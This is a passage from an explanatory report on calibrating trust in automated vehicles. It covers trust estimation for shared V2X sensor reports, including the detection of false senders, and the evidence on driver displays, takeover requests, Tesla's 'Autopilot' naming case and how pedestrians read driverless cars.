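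If a second sender with the same record reports the same pedestrian, the receiver has to decide how to combine the two opinions. Cumulative fusion treats them as independent and adds up their evidence, which raises the belief to 0.79 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.21. Averaging fusion is for opinions that depend on each other, and here it leaves the belief and uncertainty the same as with one sender. Two cars driving nose to tail may have misread the same reflection, in which case cumulative fusion would make the receiver too confident. Neither method tests for independence, so the designer or the software has to judge how independent the senders are.

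*A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) tried the approach in a real-world experiment, combining four tests of data from a roadside unit into one estimate of reliability, and reported good results. A fixed unit is easier to assess than a passing car because its position is known and vehicles can build up a record of it over months.

### An early test with a hidden pedestrian

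*TruPercept* (Hurl, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) added trust estimates to cooperative perception at a time when most methods assumed that received data were correct. In this system, each vehicle checks other vehicles' reports against its own detections, and its assessment counts for more if its laser scanner has a good view of the object. A central server collects the assessments, calculates a trust score for every vehicle and sends the scores back.

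The team tested the system on images and laser data from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In one scene, a pedestrian walked out from behind a parked truck. An oncoming car could detect her, but its broadcast also included a nonexistent vehicle in the receiver's path. The trust calculation found the pedestrian but only lowered the false vehicle's score. Adding the laser check for empty space removed the false vehicle and kept the pedestrian.

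Results from ordinary driving were much less encouraging. The simplest version of the system made detection worse, and the best version barely improved it. Average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, rose from 36.3% to 36.7% for cars and from 57.3% to 58.5% for pedestrians. Vehicles gained more, up to 5 percentage points, when they kept their own detections and took only an object's position and orientation from the vehicle closest to it. This is a much more limited kind of reliance, because a report can refine what the receiver has detected but can't add new objects.

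The trust scores did not separate honest vehicles, which averaged 0.27, from vehicles whose reports had objects randomly missing or added, which averaged 0.25. Deliberately deceptive vehicles averaged 0.13. Honest vehicles probably scored low because their detectors detected many objects that weren't there, which suggests that better detectors would make the trust scores more useful. Hurl and colleagues also found the system weak against coordinated false reports from 10% of the vehicles.

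### One false report among many true ones

A more basic weakness of a single trust score per sender is that it can hide a repeated error among many true reports. In this invented example, a sender reports 20 objects in every update, and one of them doesn't exist. After ten updates, 190 of its reports have been right and 10 wrong, so belief in the sender is 190/202, or 0.94. Further updates don't lower this score, because each adds 19 true reports and only one false one. If the receiver keeps a separate record for the false object, that record has no confirmed reports and 10 refuted ones after ten updates, so disbelief in the object is 10/12, or 0.83.

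Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, built a trust estimator called SABER around this idea. It works in four steps:

1. The software keeps a general trust score for each sender.
2. It looks for repeated disagreements about an object near one of the vehicles. A running total rises when a sender leaves out a known object or reports an unmatched one, and falls when the sender's report fits.
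3. When the total passes a limit, the software opens a separate record for that sender and that object, and compares the sender's reports with other vehicles' evidence.
4. The worst of these records limits the sender's overall trust.

The limit in the second step protects honest vehicles because brief errors rarely exceed it, and most of these vehicles' mistakes are brief and concern objects more than 50 metres away. The third step excludes the sender's own reports from the evidence used to judge it. When the team removed this exclusion without changing the alarm threshold, detection of senders that hid an object fell from 90% to 6%, and detection of senders that invented one fell from 100% to zero.

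The tests used scenes from OPV2V, a simulated dataset, with three to five connected vehicles in each. One vehicle reported honestly for ten frames and falsely for the next ten. The table shows the results when vehicles shared lists of objects and the false reports concerned one object. MATE is an earlier estimator that pools the evidence about all objects.

| False report | Estimator | Deceptive senders flagged | Honest senders flagged |
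|---|---|---|---|
| Real object left out | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Real object left out | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Nonexistent object added | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Nonexistent object added | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

SABER was less successful when vehicles shared partly processed sensor data instead of lists. It flagged between 49% and 88% of deceptive senders, depending on the kind of falsification, with false alarms below 2%. It missed some senders because their attempts at falsification failed and left nothing to detect. Another method, LUCIA, did better against one kind of falsification, flagging 91% of deceptive senders compared with SABER's 86%.

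As with collision warnings, most alarms will be false if the danger is rare. If one sender in 1,000 is deceptive, software that flags every deceptive sender and 1% of honest ones will flag about ten honest senders for each deceptive one. This is tolerable if a flag only makes the receiver disregard one report for a few seconds, although that report might have been about a real pedestrian. Such a flag would be a poor basis for excluding a vehicle from the network.

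Liu and colleagues acknowledge that false reports lasting only one or two frames may end before the estimator responds. The estimator also needs enough honest sources. If one vehicle reports an object, another reports nothing there, and both have similar records, it can't tell which is right. The team states that its results don't show the estimator is ready for use on the road.

### When the majority is wrong

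More reports help only if each source is reasonably reliable and the sources' errors are independent. If five vehicles are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right 99% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. If low sun blinds all five cameras at once, five matching reports are hardly better than one.

*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler et al., 2025) proposes giving more weight to the vehicles with the best view. The method ranks vehicles by qualities such as distance, viewing angle and sensor quality. One vehicle ranks above another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Like the capability model for drivers, this approach bases trust on fitness for the task at hand. Under the "two-expert" rule, a vehicle changes its conclusion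 only if the two best-placed vehicles both disagree with it.

In their example, five vehicles are at a junction. Three detect a pedestrian on the crossing, and two report that it is free. One of those two has no image of her, so its "free" means only that it detected nothing. A simple vote would count this as evidence that she isn't there. SABER avoids the problem by counting a vehicle's failure to detect an object against another vehicle's report only if the first vehicle has declared that it could observe the place.

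Saidi and colleagues compared the rules on randomly generated groups of 20 vehicles whose individual conclusions were wrong 52.7% of the time. They reported that the two-expert rule corrected 50.8% and introduced 2% new errors, while majority voting corrected 8% and introduced 50%. The comparison was almost certain to favour the two-expert rule, because the team generated the data on the assumption that better-placed vehicles make fewer mistakes. Majority voting was also bound to do badly in groups that were wrong more often than right. Majority voting did better than the two-expert rule in groups where every vehicle was good, and no rule helped in uniformly poor groups.

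Ranking by viewpoint is suited to handling honest mistakes, but the receiver still needs separate checks for deceit. A deceptive vehicle could have the best view of the crossing, and if vehicles describe their own sensors and position, it could also exaggerate how good they are.

### How much trust is enough to brake?

A vehicle can use its opinion about a message once it knows how much belief an action requires. 5GAA proposes that manufacturers set a required trust level during design, based on the risk, and that the vehicle compare it with the actual level while driving. In one example, a car must decide whether to brake after the vehicle ahead reports an emergency stop. The required level for position data is a belief of at least 0.52, a disbelief of at most 0.175 and an uncertainty of at most 0.4.

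The report of the pedestrian behind the van, with belief 0.65 and uncertainty 0.35, would pass these limits. An opinion with belief 0.43, disbelief 0.20 and uncertainty 0.37 would fail on both belief and disbelief.

A vehicle can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. 5GAA suggests braking at up to 8 m/s² on the best evidence, 4 m/s² on weaker evidence that still passes, and 2 m/s² on evidence that narrowly fails, while the car looks for confirmation from its own sensors. Its worked example appears to swap two cases, since it allows the hardest braking for a belief of 0.66 and only half as much for 0.77. The principle is still sensible, because gentle braking gains time and does little harm if the report is false.

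The limits need to be chosen carefully. In 5GAA's example, the limits for the integrity of received braking messages are a belief of at least 0.4, a disbelief of at most 0.7 and an uncertainty of at most 0.6. A message with belief 0.4 and disbelief 0.6 would pass, even though there is more evidence against it than for it. 5GAA justifies the low requirement by saying that the car relies mainly on its own sensors. The requirement would be reasonable for a dashboard warning, but not for hard braking based on the message alone.

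The car can accept a request for caution more readily than permission to proceed, as it can with a remote assistant's answer. It can slow down for a reported hidden pedestrian on modest evidence, but it would need far stronger evidence to overtake because of a report that the oncoming lane is clear.

5GAA's proposal builds on CONNECT, an EU research project that ended in 2025. According to CORDIS's *Continuous and Efficient Cooperative Trust Management for Resilient CCAM*, the project's trust assessment framework combines subjective logic with evidence gathered during operation, such as whether a vehicle's computers are still running the approved software. It also uses reports of misbehaviour, meaning that a participant in the network has sent incorrect data. In a junction example presented by IRT SystemX, a nearby server uses these reports to rate each sender, and the receiving vehicle combines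 that rating with its own checks of the data.

*Vehicle-to-Everything Trust* (Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype of this framework in a simulation of cooperative cruise control, in which cars use each other's data to keep their distance. The prototype reduced crashes by 86% compared with a single security mechanism when cars received three types of false data. This supports combining several kinds of evidence, but crash results from staged attacks don't show how often the framework would reject good data in normal traffic.

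### Short encounters and changing identities

A trust record takes time to build. Suppose an unknown sender reports the pedestrian behind the van with the same belief of 0.9 and uncertainty of 0.1. Under 5GAA's limits for position data, the receiver would need four confirmed reports from that sender, and none refuted, before it could act. Messages arrive several times a second, but ten updates about the same parked car hardly count as ten separate tests of the sender. In the *TruPercept* data, vehicles stayed near each other for only about 15 seconds on average.

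Hurl and colleagues used a central server so that a vehicle could use other vehicles' experience with a sender. The trust score of a deceptive car fell from 0.81 to 0.15, but only after 50 frames of false reports. At the dataset's rate of one frame per second, that would take 50 seconds, more than three times as long as a typical encounter.

*Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) also gives the task to a central coordinator, which adds up good and bad evidence about each vehicle. Trust falls quickly after a bad act and recovers slowly. This protects other vehicles from a sender that alternates between good and bad behaviour, but a vehicle with a brief sensor fault also stays distrusted for longer. The method assumes that the coordinator is trustworthy.

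Privacy measures make a lasting record harder to keep. Connected vehicles change the identities in their messages from time to time so that nobody can follow a particular car by its broadcasts. After a change, a receiver no longer recognizes a car that had 80 confirmed reports, and its uncertainty about that car returns to 1. A deceptive sender loses its bad record in the same way.

The receiver could use the whole fleet's average record as the base rate for every unfamiliar sender. If 98% of signed reports were true, a new identity would start with a probability of 0.98, even though belief based on its own record was zero. This would be well calibrated on average, but a car that had just replaced an identity with a bad record would also start at 0.98.

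An authority that can link a car's successive identities could preserve the car's record, but this would reduce privacy somewhat. The European standards body ETSI has specified how vehicles report misbehaviour to a central authority, which tries to identify the stations sending incorrect data. CONNECT simplifies its evidence before sending it, to reveal less about each vehicle. *Trust as a Field* (2026) attaches trust to stretches of road rather than to vehicles, and estimates it from scattered measurements. Such a map could show where data tend to be unreliable without following individual cars, but it could not show which of two conflicting senders to believe.

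Checks on the data itself still work when a sender changes its identity. A receiver can immediately test an unfamiliar sender's report against physics, its own sensors and other witnesses' reports, so it should rely mostly on these checks in a brief encounter.

### What is on the road and what is simulated

Volkswagen has fitted direct car-to-car messaging as standard in Europe since the eighth-generation Golf, which went on sale in late 2019. The messages warn the driver of hazards such as a broken-down vehicle, so a false one causes a needless alert, and the driver still decides whether to brake. To show why the trustworthiness of messages matters, 5GAA changed an existing driver-warning design so that the car brakes automatically.

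Signatures and certificates are established technology, and simple plausibility checks are easy to add. The trust estimators are at a much earlier stage. SABER, *TruPercept* and the two-expert rule have been tested only on simulated data, and the crash study also tested CONNECT's framework on simulated data. At CONNECT's closing event in September 2025, ICCS, a project partner, reported live demonstrations of the cryptographic mechanisms, but these did not show how well the trust scores work in traffic.

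Researchers choose how many senders lie or fail in these tests, as they do with failures in driving simulators, but a manufacturer setting a base rate or an alarm threshold needs to know how often senders do so on the road. Cars could collect this data by recording each report of a hidden object and checking it when the object comes into view, without acting on the report. This would reveal faults and delays fairly quickly, but lies may be too rare to measure, and they could become more common once cars began to brake in response to other machines' reports.

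## What should the vehicle tell the people inside it?

People inside a vehicle need different information depending on their role. At Level 2, the driver needs to know what the car can't handle, because nobody else will catch its mistakes. At Level 3, the driver mainly needs to know how soon she may have to take over. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't take over, so information can only help her feel at ease, call for help or decide whether to ride.

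Carmakers inform people through displays, spoken messages, warnings, manuals and even the product's name. Researchers often judge these by whether they raise trust, but that is the wrong test when people already expect too much of the car.

### Why more trust can mean worse calibration

In this invented example, a car handles 95% of difficult encounters by day and 50% at night. Drivers without a display have a trust of 0.60 day and night. One display shows an attractive animation of the surrounding traffic, and another shows a bar that shrinks when the car is less likely to handle a difficult encounter.

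| | Trust by day | Gap by day | Trust at night | Gap at night | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Animation | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| Confidence bar | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.70 |

The animation would score higher on average trust, but it triples overtrust at night. A study of daytime driving alone would miss this, because both displays bring trust closer to the car's ability by day.

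A test of calibration needs conditions in which the system performs well and conditions in which it performs poorly, with separate results for each. Some of the poor conditions have to be hard for drivers to recognize without the display. If the car fails only in thick fog, drivers may trust it less because of the fog, whatever the display shows. The test should record both what drivers do and what they report.

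*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites an experiment outside driving, with an automated aid for recognizing targets. More information about how the aid worked led to the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable.

Tatasciore et al. (2024) found no net benefit from showing people how confident an automated adviser was. But people relied on it less when its confidence was low, rejecting more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. These effects can cancel out in an average.

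### How confident is the car?

A confidence display shows the software's estimate of how likely the car is to cope. It is meant to keep people's trust in line with the car's ability from moment to moment.

In 2013 Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. Some drivers saw a seven-bar scale showing how well the car could manage. They took over sooner when necessary than drivers without the scale, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. Helldin and colleagues interpreted this as better calibration, but a lower overall trust rating doesn't show whether trust rose and fell with the bars.

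Beller and colleagues reported the opposite effect on trust in the same year. Their display showed a simple symbol with human features when the automation was uncertain. It raised trust, and drivers also kept a larger safety margin when the automation failed. Both displays improved takeovers, but one raised stated trust and the other lowered it, so the direction of the change is weak evidence of whether a display works.

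Neither experiment shows what happens when the display is wrong. Lee and Pitts examined this in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (2026), with 20 people in a simulator. Drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the car more, when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability. The study is too small to establish how inaccurate a display can be before it does more harm than good.

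An earlier simulator study suggests that drivers may not notice such a display's faults. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, a car sometimes announced reduced confidence and sometimes drifted out of its lane. When the notices predicted the drifts poorly and drivers could not see a cause, drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began, and some responded late. Fewer responded late when every notice matched a real need to take over. But drivers judged the notices useful and acceptable in all conditions, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

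A rough calculation shows why accurate notices are hard to achieve. Suppose that a car handles 95% of encounters. Its display reads "low" before 80% of the failures, but also before 10% of the successes:

- After a "low" reading, the chance of failure is (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30%.
- After a "high" reading, it is (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.2%.

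Seven in ten "low" readings would not be followed by a failure, so drivers might learn to ignore them. The "high" readings are a bigger danger at Level 2, because a driver who looked up only when the display read "low" would miss a fifth of the failures. The longer time drivers spent looking away in Helldin's experiment would be welcome at Level 3 but would be misuse at Level 2.

The display also can't warn of a failure that the software doesn't predict. For example, the software won't lower its confidence estimate because of a stopped vehicle it hasn't detected. But some limits are known in advance, such as the speed above which the cruise control in the San Antonio crash ignored some stationary vehicles. The car could have displayed that limit without estimating anything.

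### What does the car detect, and what will it do next?

Other displays show what the car has detected and the path it plans to take, so the driver can compare both with what she sees on the road. If the planned path runs through a parked lorry, she knows she has to act.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with such displays. Showing the car's planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. In another experiment, a display that coloured objects in the scene by type improved people's situational awareness without changing their trust.

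Gao, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing calibration in *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context*, which examined whether drivers' trust changed with the level of risk outside the car. A redesigned instrument panel could show what was around the car and what was likely to happen next. Trust changed with risk only when the panel gave both kinds of information. But risk is only a stand-in for the car's ability. If a busy junction is risky but well within the car's ability, a driver who trusts the car less there becomes less well calibrated.

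Fewer interventions are just as ambiguous. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that showing drivers the car's view of a complex urban scene made them switch the automation off less often, without slowing their response when they had to take over. This is an improvement if the drivers had been switching it off when it was working properly, but it removes a safeguard if some of them had been correcting its mistakes.

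The hardest case is a silent failure, in which the car misperceives the road but keeps driving without requesting help. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied such failures at Level 2 with 48 people in a simulator, using displays projected onto the windscreen. Unlike a dashboard screen, a projection lets the driver see the road and what the car has detected in the same place. She still has to notice that something is missing from the projection, which is harder than noticing a warning light, and she will notice neither if she is looking down at directions.

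### Explaining what the car does and why

An explanation gives a reason for the car's behaviour. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) argues that information about how a car operates helps people understand it better and so calibrate their trust in it, especially when the car does something unexpected.

An influential 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues tested what a car should explain. In a simulator, 64 people drove a car that could brake by itself and announced each time it was about to. Messages that gave only the action, such as "The car is braking," led to poor driving. Drivers did better with messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead," and preferred them. Giving both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so the messages people liked best were not the safest.

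The timing of an explanation also matters. In a 32-person simulator study in 2019, Du and colleagues found that participants trusted the vehicle more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained it afterwards. The driver can also object to an action explained in advance, while a later explanation can only help her with the next encounter.

Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when explanations are wrong. Thirty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car with a small robot that announced events and asked them to take over. The robot was always accurate for half of them, but one in three of its statements to the other half was false. On the first drive, the robot always gave the reason along with the event. On the second, it gave only the event, and people could ask for more.

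| | Accurate robot | Inaccurate robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to take over | 1.54 s | 2.45 s |
| Number of takeovers, full explanations | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Number of takeovers, brief messages | More | Fewer |
| Stated trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A car at 110 km/h travels 28 metres during the 0.9-second delay. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers needed the extra time to check the robot's claims against the road. Drivers' scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly, although the robot's accuracy had changed their behaviour.

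Taylor and colleagues also conclude that full explanations kept people from noticing that the robot was unreliable, because people complied less with the inaccurate robot only when its messages were brief. The evidence is thin. People took over in 231 of 240 cases, so the comparison depends on nine refusals. The brief messages always came on the second drive, when people had had more time to notice the errors. And the car asked for help only when it had reached its limits, so taking over was sensible even if part of the explanation was wrong, and fewer takeovers may have meant worse reliance.

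Longer explanations can also take up attention. Taylor and colleagues cite research on giving people a system's plan, its reasoning and its predictions. When time was short, people given all three trusted the system more than when they were given only the plan and predictions, but they were less aware and performed worse. A driver with five seconds to act needs to know where the obstacle is, and the car can later explain how it detected it.

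Much of the research still aims to increase people's trust. *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) examines which types of explanation would build trust, given that many people are reluctant to hand over control. It distinguishes cognitive trust, which is based on judging what the car can do, from affective trust, which is based on feelings towards it. This distinction is also useful for calibration, because reassuring words might raise affective trust without teaching the driver when the car fails.

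### Takeover requests and attention warnings

A Level 3 vehicle uses a takeover request to tell the driver that she will soon have to drive. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both conditions, but with five seconds' notice they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. On public roads, drivers can take around 15 seconds after a request to watch the road as much as they do in manual driving. Measuring only how soon the driver touches the wheel will therefore overestimate how ready she is.

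The car can give more notice when it can predict the end of its operating area, such as a motorway exit. *When there is no rush to take over* tested takeover requests for this situation with 32 people in a simulator. The car first gave information, then a warning and finally a command. This escalation lets the driver finish what she is doing and keeps the most urgent signal for when she has to act. But if the early message comes long before anything happens, she may learn to wait for the command.

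Drivers can become habituated to attention warnings too. The Tesla drivers who triggered a warning about every three miles learned when to expect the next one. Such warnings can also feel like a punishment. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call, after which the car would "get mad at you, and beep, and then it'll kick you out." Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

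Being "kicked out" of the automation creates its own safety risk, because the car hands the steering to someone it has just classed as inattentive. It is safer for the car to get the driver's attention first, slow down if she doesn't respond, and lock her out of the automation only once she is driving.

Warnings keep people's eyes on the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) on a track with 106 Volvo employees, who supervised a car as it followed another at up to 70 km/h. After the supervised car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the car in front swerved and revealed a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

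| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief | None | The car braked by itself, and one driver had steered before it did |
| 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 crashed |
| 30 | Classroom training | To watch the road | 7 crashed |
| 30 | Classroom training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 crashed |

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the hazard appeared. None of the 16 drivers in the second group looked away for that long. Yet 21 (28%) of the 76 people whose car did not brake by itself hit the object, including five from the second group who had watched the road continuously for the last five seconds. Holding the wheel made no significant difference.

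Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They rated their trust in its ability to handle the situation at 6.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.84 among those who avoided the object. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining why they hadn't braked. They also knew they were on a test track with a safety driver, so fewer than one in four might hit a real car. Even so, the result shows a limit of attention monitoring, which can detect that a driver is looking at a hazard but not whether she knows she has to deal with it.

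### Does a fluent assistant make the driving seem better?

A conversational assistant can answer questions, adapt its explanations and prepare the driver to take over. Feng suggests that trust in the assistant's advice might extend to the vehicle's driving, but nobody has yet shown this.

Feng proposes varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately, while presenting both in a similar way. In the simplest version, each driver would get one of four combinations:

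| | Car drives well | Car drives poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives good advice | Both deserve trust | Trust in the advice may spread to the driving |
| Assistant gives poor advice | Distrust of the advice may spread to the driving | Neither deserves trust |

If drivers of the car that drove poorly looked away for longer when the advice was good, trust would have carried over from the advice to the driving. Feng argues that favourable ratings are weaker evidence than what people later delegate, how they monitor the car and how they respond to its limits. The experiment by Taylor and colleagues partly tested whether trust carries over, by varying the robot's accuracy while keeping the driving the same. It found no significant change in stated trust, but with 15 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one.

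Feng notes that "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" imply different duties, and that a generated paraphrase can change how certain a message sounds or what it seems to permit. Telling a driver she can continue reading may be correct at Level 3 but would encourage misuse at Level 2. Carmakers could use fixed wording for any message that assigns responsibility and let the assistant generate wording only for other messages.

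An assistant that apologizes well for a bad manoeuvre can also mislead the driver, who may accept the automation again before anyone has improved it. Feng suggests judging such attempts to repair trust by what people later let the car do. Passengers' satisfaction is a poor guide, since in one study of negotiation with an automated vehicle, people rated it favourably even while trying to get round its refusal to speed.

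Talking also takes time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that drivers need seven seconds on average to get ready, with a standard deviation of two. If a car has ten seconds left and uses four of them to ask which lane is open, and the driver starts getting ready only after answering, her chance of being ready in time falls from 93% to 31%. The same question would do little harm a minute earlier. Conversation might also keep a tired driver awake. Feng cites a test-track study in which it changed how sleepy people felt and how engaged they looked, but it remains unresolved whether they took over any better.

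### Manuals and training

Training can give drivers the right expectations before their first trip. In the experiments by Kraus et al., drivers who had learned about a possible malfunction did not lose significant trust when it happened. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* compared five ways of introducing 418 people to a system that classifies skin lesions. Telling people about the system's limitations was the only approach that reliably affected how closely their trust in individual predictions matched its performance. Their calibration didn't steadily improve with experience over 15 cases, so drivers may not work out a car's limits for themselves.

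Information can help owners only if it reaches them. Dikmen, in a University of Waterloo thesis, surveyed Tesla drivers and found that they did not use the owner's manual. Their trust was high and grew with use, even though failures were common. According to Mohammad et al., the growing variety of automated functions also makes it difficult for drivers to keep track of what their car offers and how it behaves. They may then misjudge which mode is active or overlook one altogether.

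Knowing about a limit may not be enough to make a driver act on it. Victor's team gave 60 people half an hour of training, with videos of situations the car could not handle, and 16 of them crashed (27%). Of the 16 people who had only read the manual, five crashed (31%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The team suggests that half an hour of smooth driving can override what people were taught. Every group whose car did not brake by itself had some instruction, so the study can't show how many drivers would have crashed without any.

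### Product names and advertising

Buyers see a product's name long before they read its manual. In a survey published in 2020, Teoh, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe to do while using five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Some respondents had probably heard of Tesla's cars, so the survey measured the effect of the name together with its reputation. It also measured only beliefs, not behaviour.

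California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over such names. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. The advertising described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat," but the cars could not drive without supervision. The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and a judge heard the case in July 2025.

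In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and said it would suspend the licence to sell if Tesla did not deal with the name "Autopilot" within 60 days.

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, so neither suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla had argued that the DMV knew about the branding for years. That may bear on whether the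 DMV acted fairly, but it doesn't change what buyers expect.

Buyers who sued over Tesla's self-driving claims have had less success. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false.

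The DMV's case established that the names were misleading, but it did not measure how they affected driving. No one knows yet whether the new wording makes owners more attentive. People who bought the system under the name "Autopilot" may keep their old expectations, and every smooth trip can make supervision seem unnecessary, despite the word "supervised" in the new name.

### Inform the driver or restrict the system?

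Some of these measures give the driver better information and leave the decisions to her. The alternative is to limit where and how fast the system works and to enforce driver attention.

The case for informing drivers is that enforcing attention doesn't ensure they know when to act. Five of the Volvo employees watched the road but still hit a rubbish bag because they did not realize that they had to act. A camera would have classified them as good supervisors. Information can also help in situations that engineers didn't list in advance, if the driver understands roughly what the car can detect. Of the drivers whose car did not brake by itself, 72% avoided the object, so many people can supervise a very reliable car, at least for half an hour.

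Restrictions also have drawbacks. Every limit on speed, road type or weather adds a point where the car hands back control and a rule for the driver to remember. People who find the limits annoying may look for ways around them or stop using a system that would have helped.

The case for restricting the system is that information only helps if it reaches the driver, stays in her memory and changes what she does within seconds. Many owners don't read the manual, and a quarter of the trained Volvo employees still crashed. *Mind Over Matter* (2025), which observed 16 people on a public motorway in a car that simulated Levels 2 and 3, argues that misuse is not only a problem of display design. Supervising may be difficult even for people who know the rules. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and with less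 time left before a collision, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves.

The evidence favours restrictions when the manufacturer knows about a limit that drivers can't easily detect. Ford knew that its cruise control would not respond to certain stationary vehicles at high speed. A dashboard notice would have been better than silence, but every driver would still have had to stay ready for an event most would never encounter. Limiting hands-free driving to speeds below those where the problem occurred, at least at night, would have protected drivers who wouldn't have read a notice. It would also have made the system less attractive to buyers, which gives carmakers a reason to prefer notices.

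Information is more useful when the car can detect that it needs help and the driver has time to respond. In the simulator, Taylor's participants took over in 96% of cases when the robot asked them to, whereas more than a quarter of the Volvo employees failed to avoid an object that their car had not warned them about. The experiments differed too much to compare directly, but a specific request removes doubt about who should act.

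Neither approach deals with a failure that the car doesn't detect and the manufacturer hasn't foreseen. Enforced attention at least gives a Level 2 driver a chance to see the hazard, and accurate expectations make her more likely to brake. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that she is in charge. A car that drives itself smoothly for hours, with only an occasional prompt to put a hand on the wheel, still relies on the driver without making it clear that she is in charge.

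## How do pedestrians and other drivers learn what to expect from the vehicle?

Pedestrians at a crossing without traffic lights judge an approaching car mainly by its speed, its distance and whether it is slowing down. They may also look for eye contact, a nod or a wave from the driver. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018) describes such encounters as negotiations over who goes first, and notes that pedestrians lose the driver's cues when the car drives itself.

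Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless taxis operate. Thirty-one mentioned making eye contact with human drivers. Nine also tried it with automated vehicles, sometimes when nobody was inside. Eye contact is fair evidence that a human driver has noticed a pedestrian, but pedestrians can't tell from an empty seat what the sensors have detected. Twenty interviewees were unsure whether the vehicles had detected them.

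Designers have tried to fill this gap by making the car's movements easier to read, adding external displays that show what it is about to do, and fitting marker lamps that indicate only that software is driving.

### Braking early

A car that brakes early gives people evidence of its intention while they still have time to use it. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, programmed a simulated car that approached a pedestrian at 48 km/h. When it yielded, it began to brake either 43 or 33 metres away and stopped 3 metres short of her. The braking rates they used imply these speeds:

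| Distance from the pedestrian | Braking from 43 m | Braking from 33 m | Not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 m | 48 km/h | 48 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 33 m | 42 km/h | 48 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 20 m | 31 km/h | 36 km/h | 48 km/h |

At 33 metres, the early-braking car already looks different from one that won't stop, while the late-braking car does not. Braking earlier delays the car by about 0.8 seconds. Braking is also an inherently reliable signal to some extent, because a car that has slowed to 31 km/h can stop in a shorter distance than one still travelling at 48 km/h.

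Pedestrians can misread what an automated vehicle is doing. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) tested spaces that pedestrians share with several automated vehicles, and one participant thought a yielding vehicle had broken down. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020), 30 people in virtual reality encountered cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively. The effect of driving style on their trust depended on whether the crossing had a traffic signal, perhaps because a red light already gives people a reason to expect the car to stop.

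### Displays of intention

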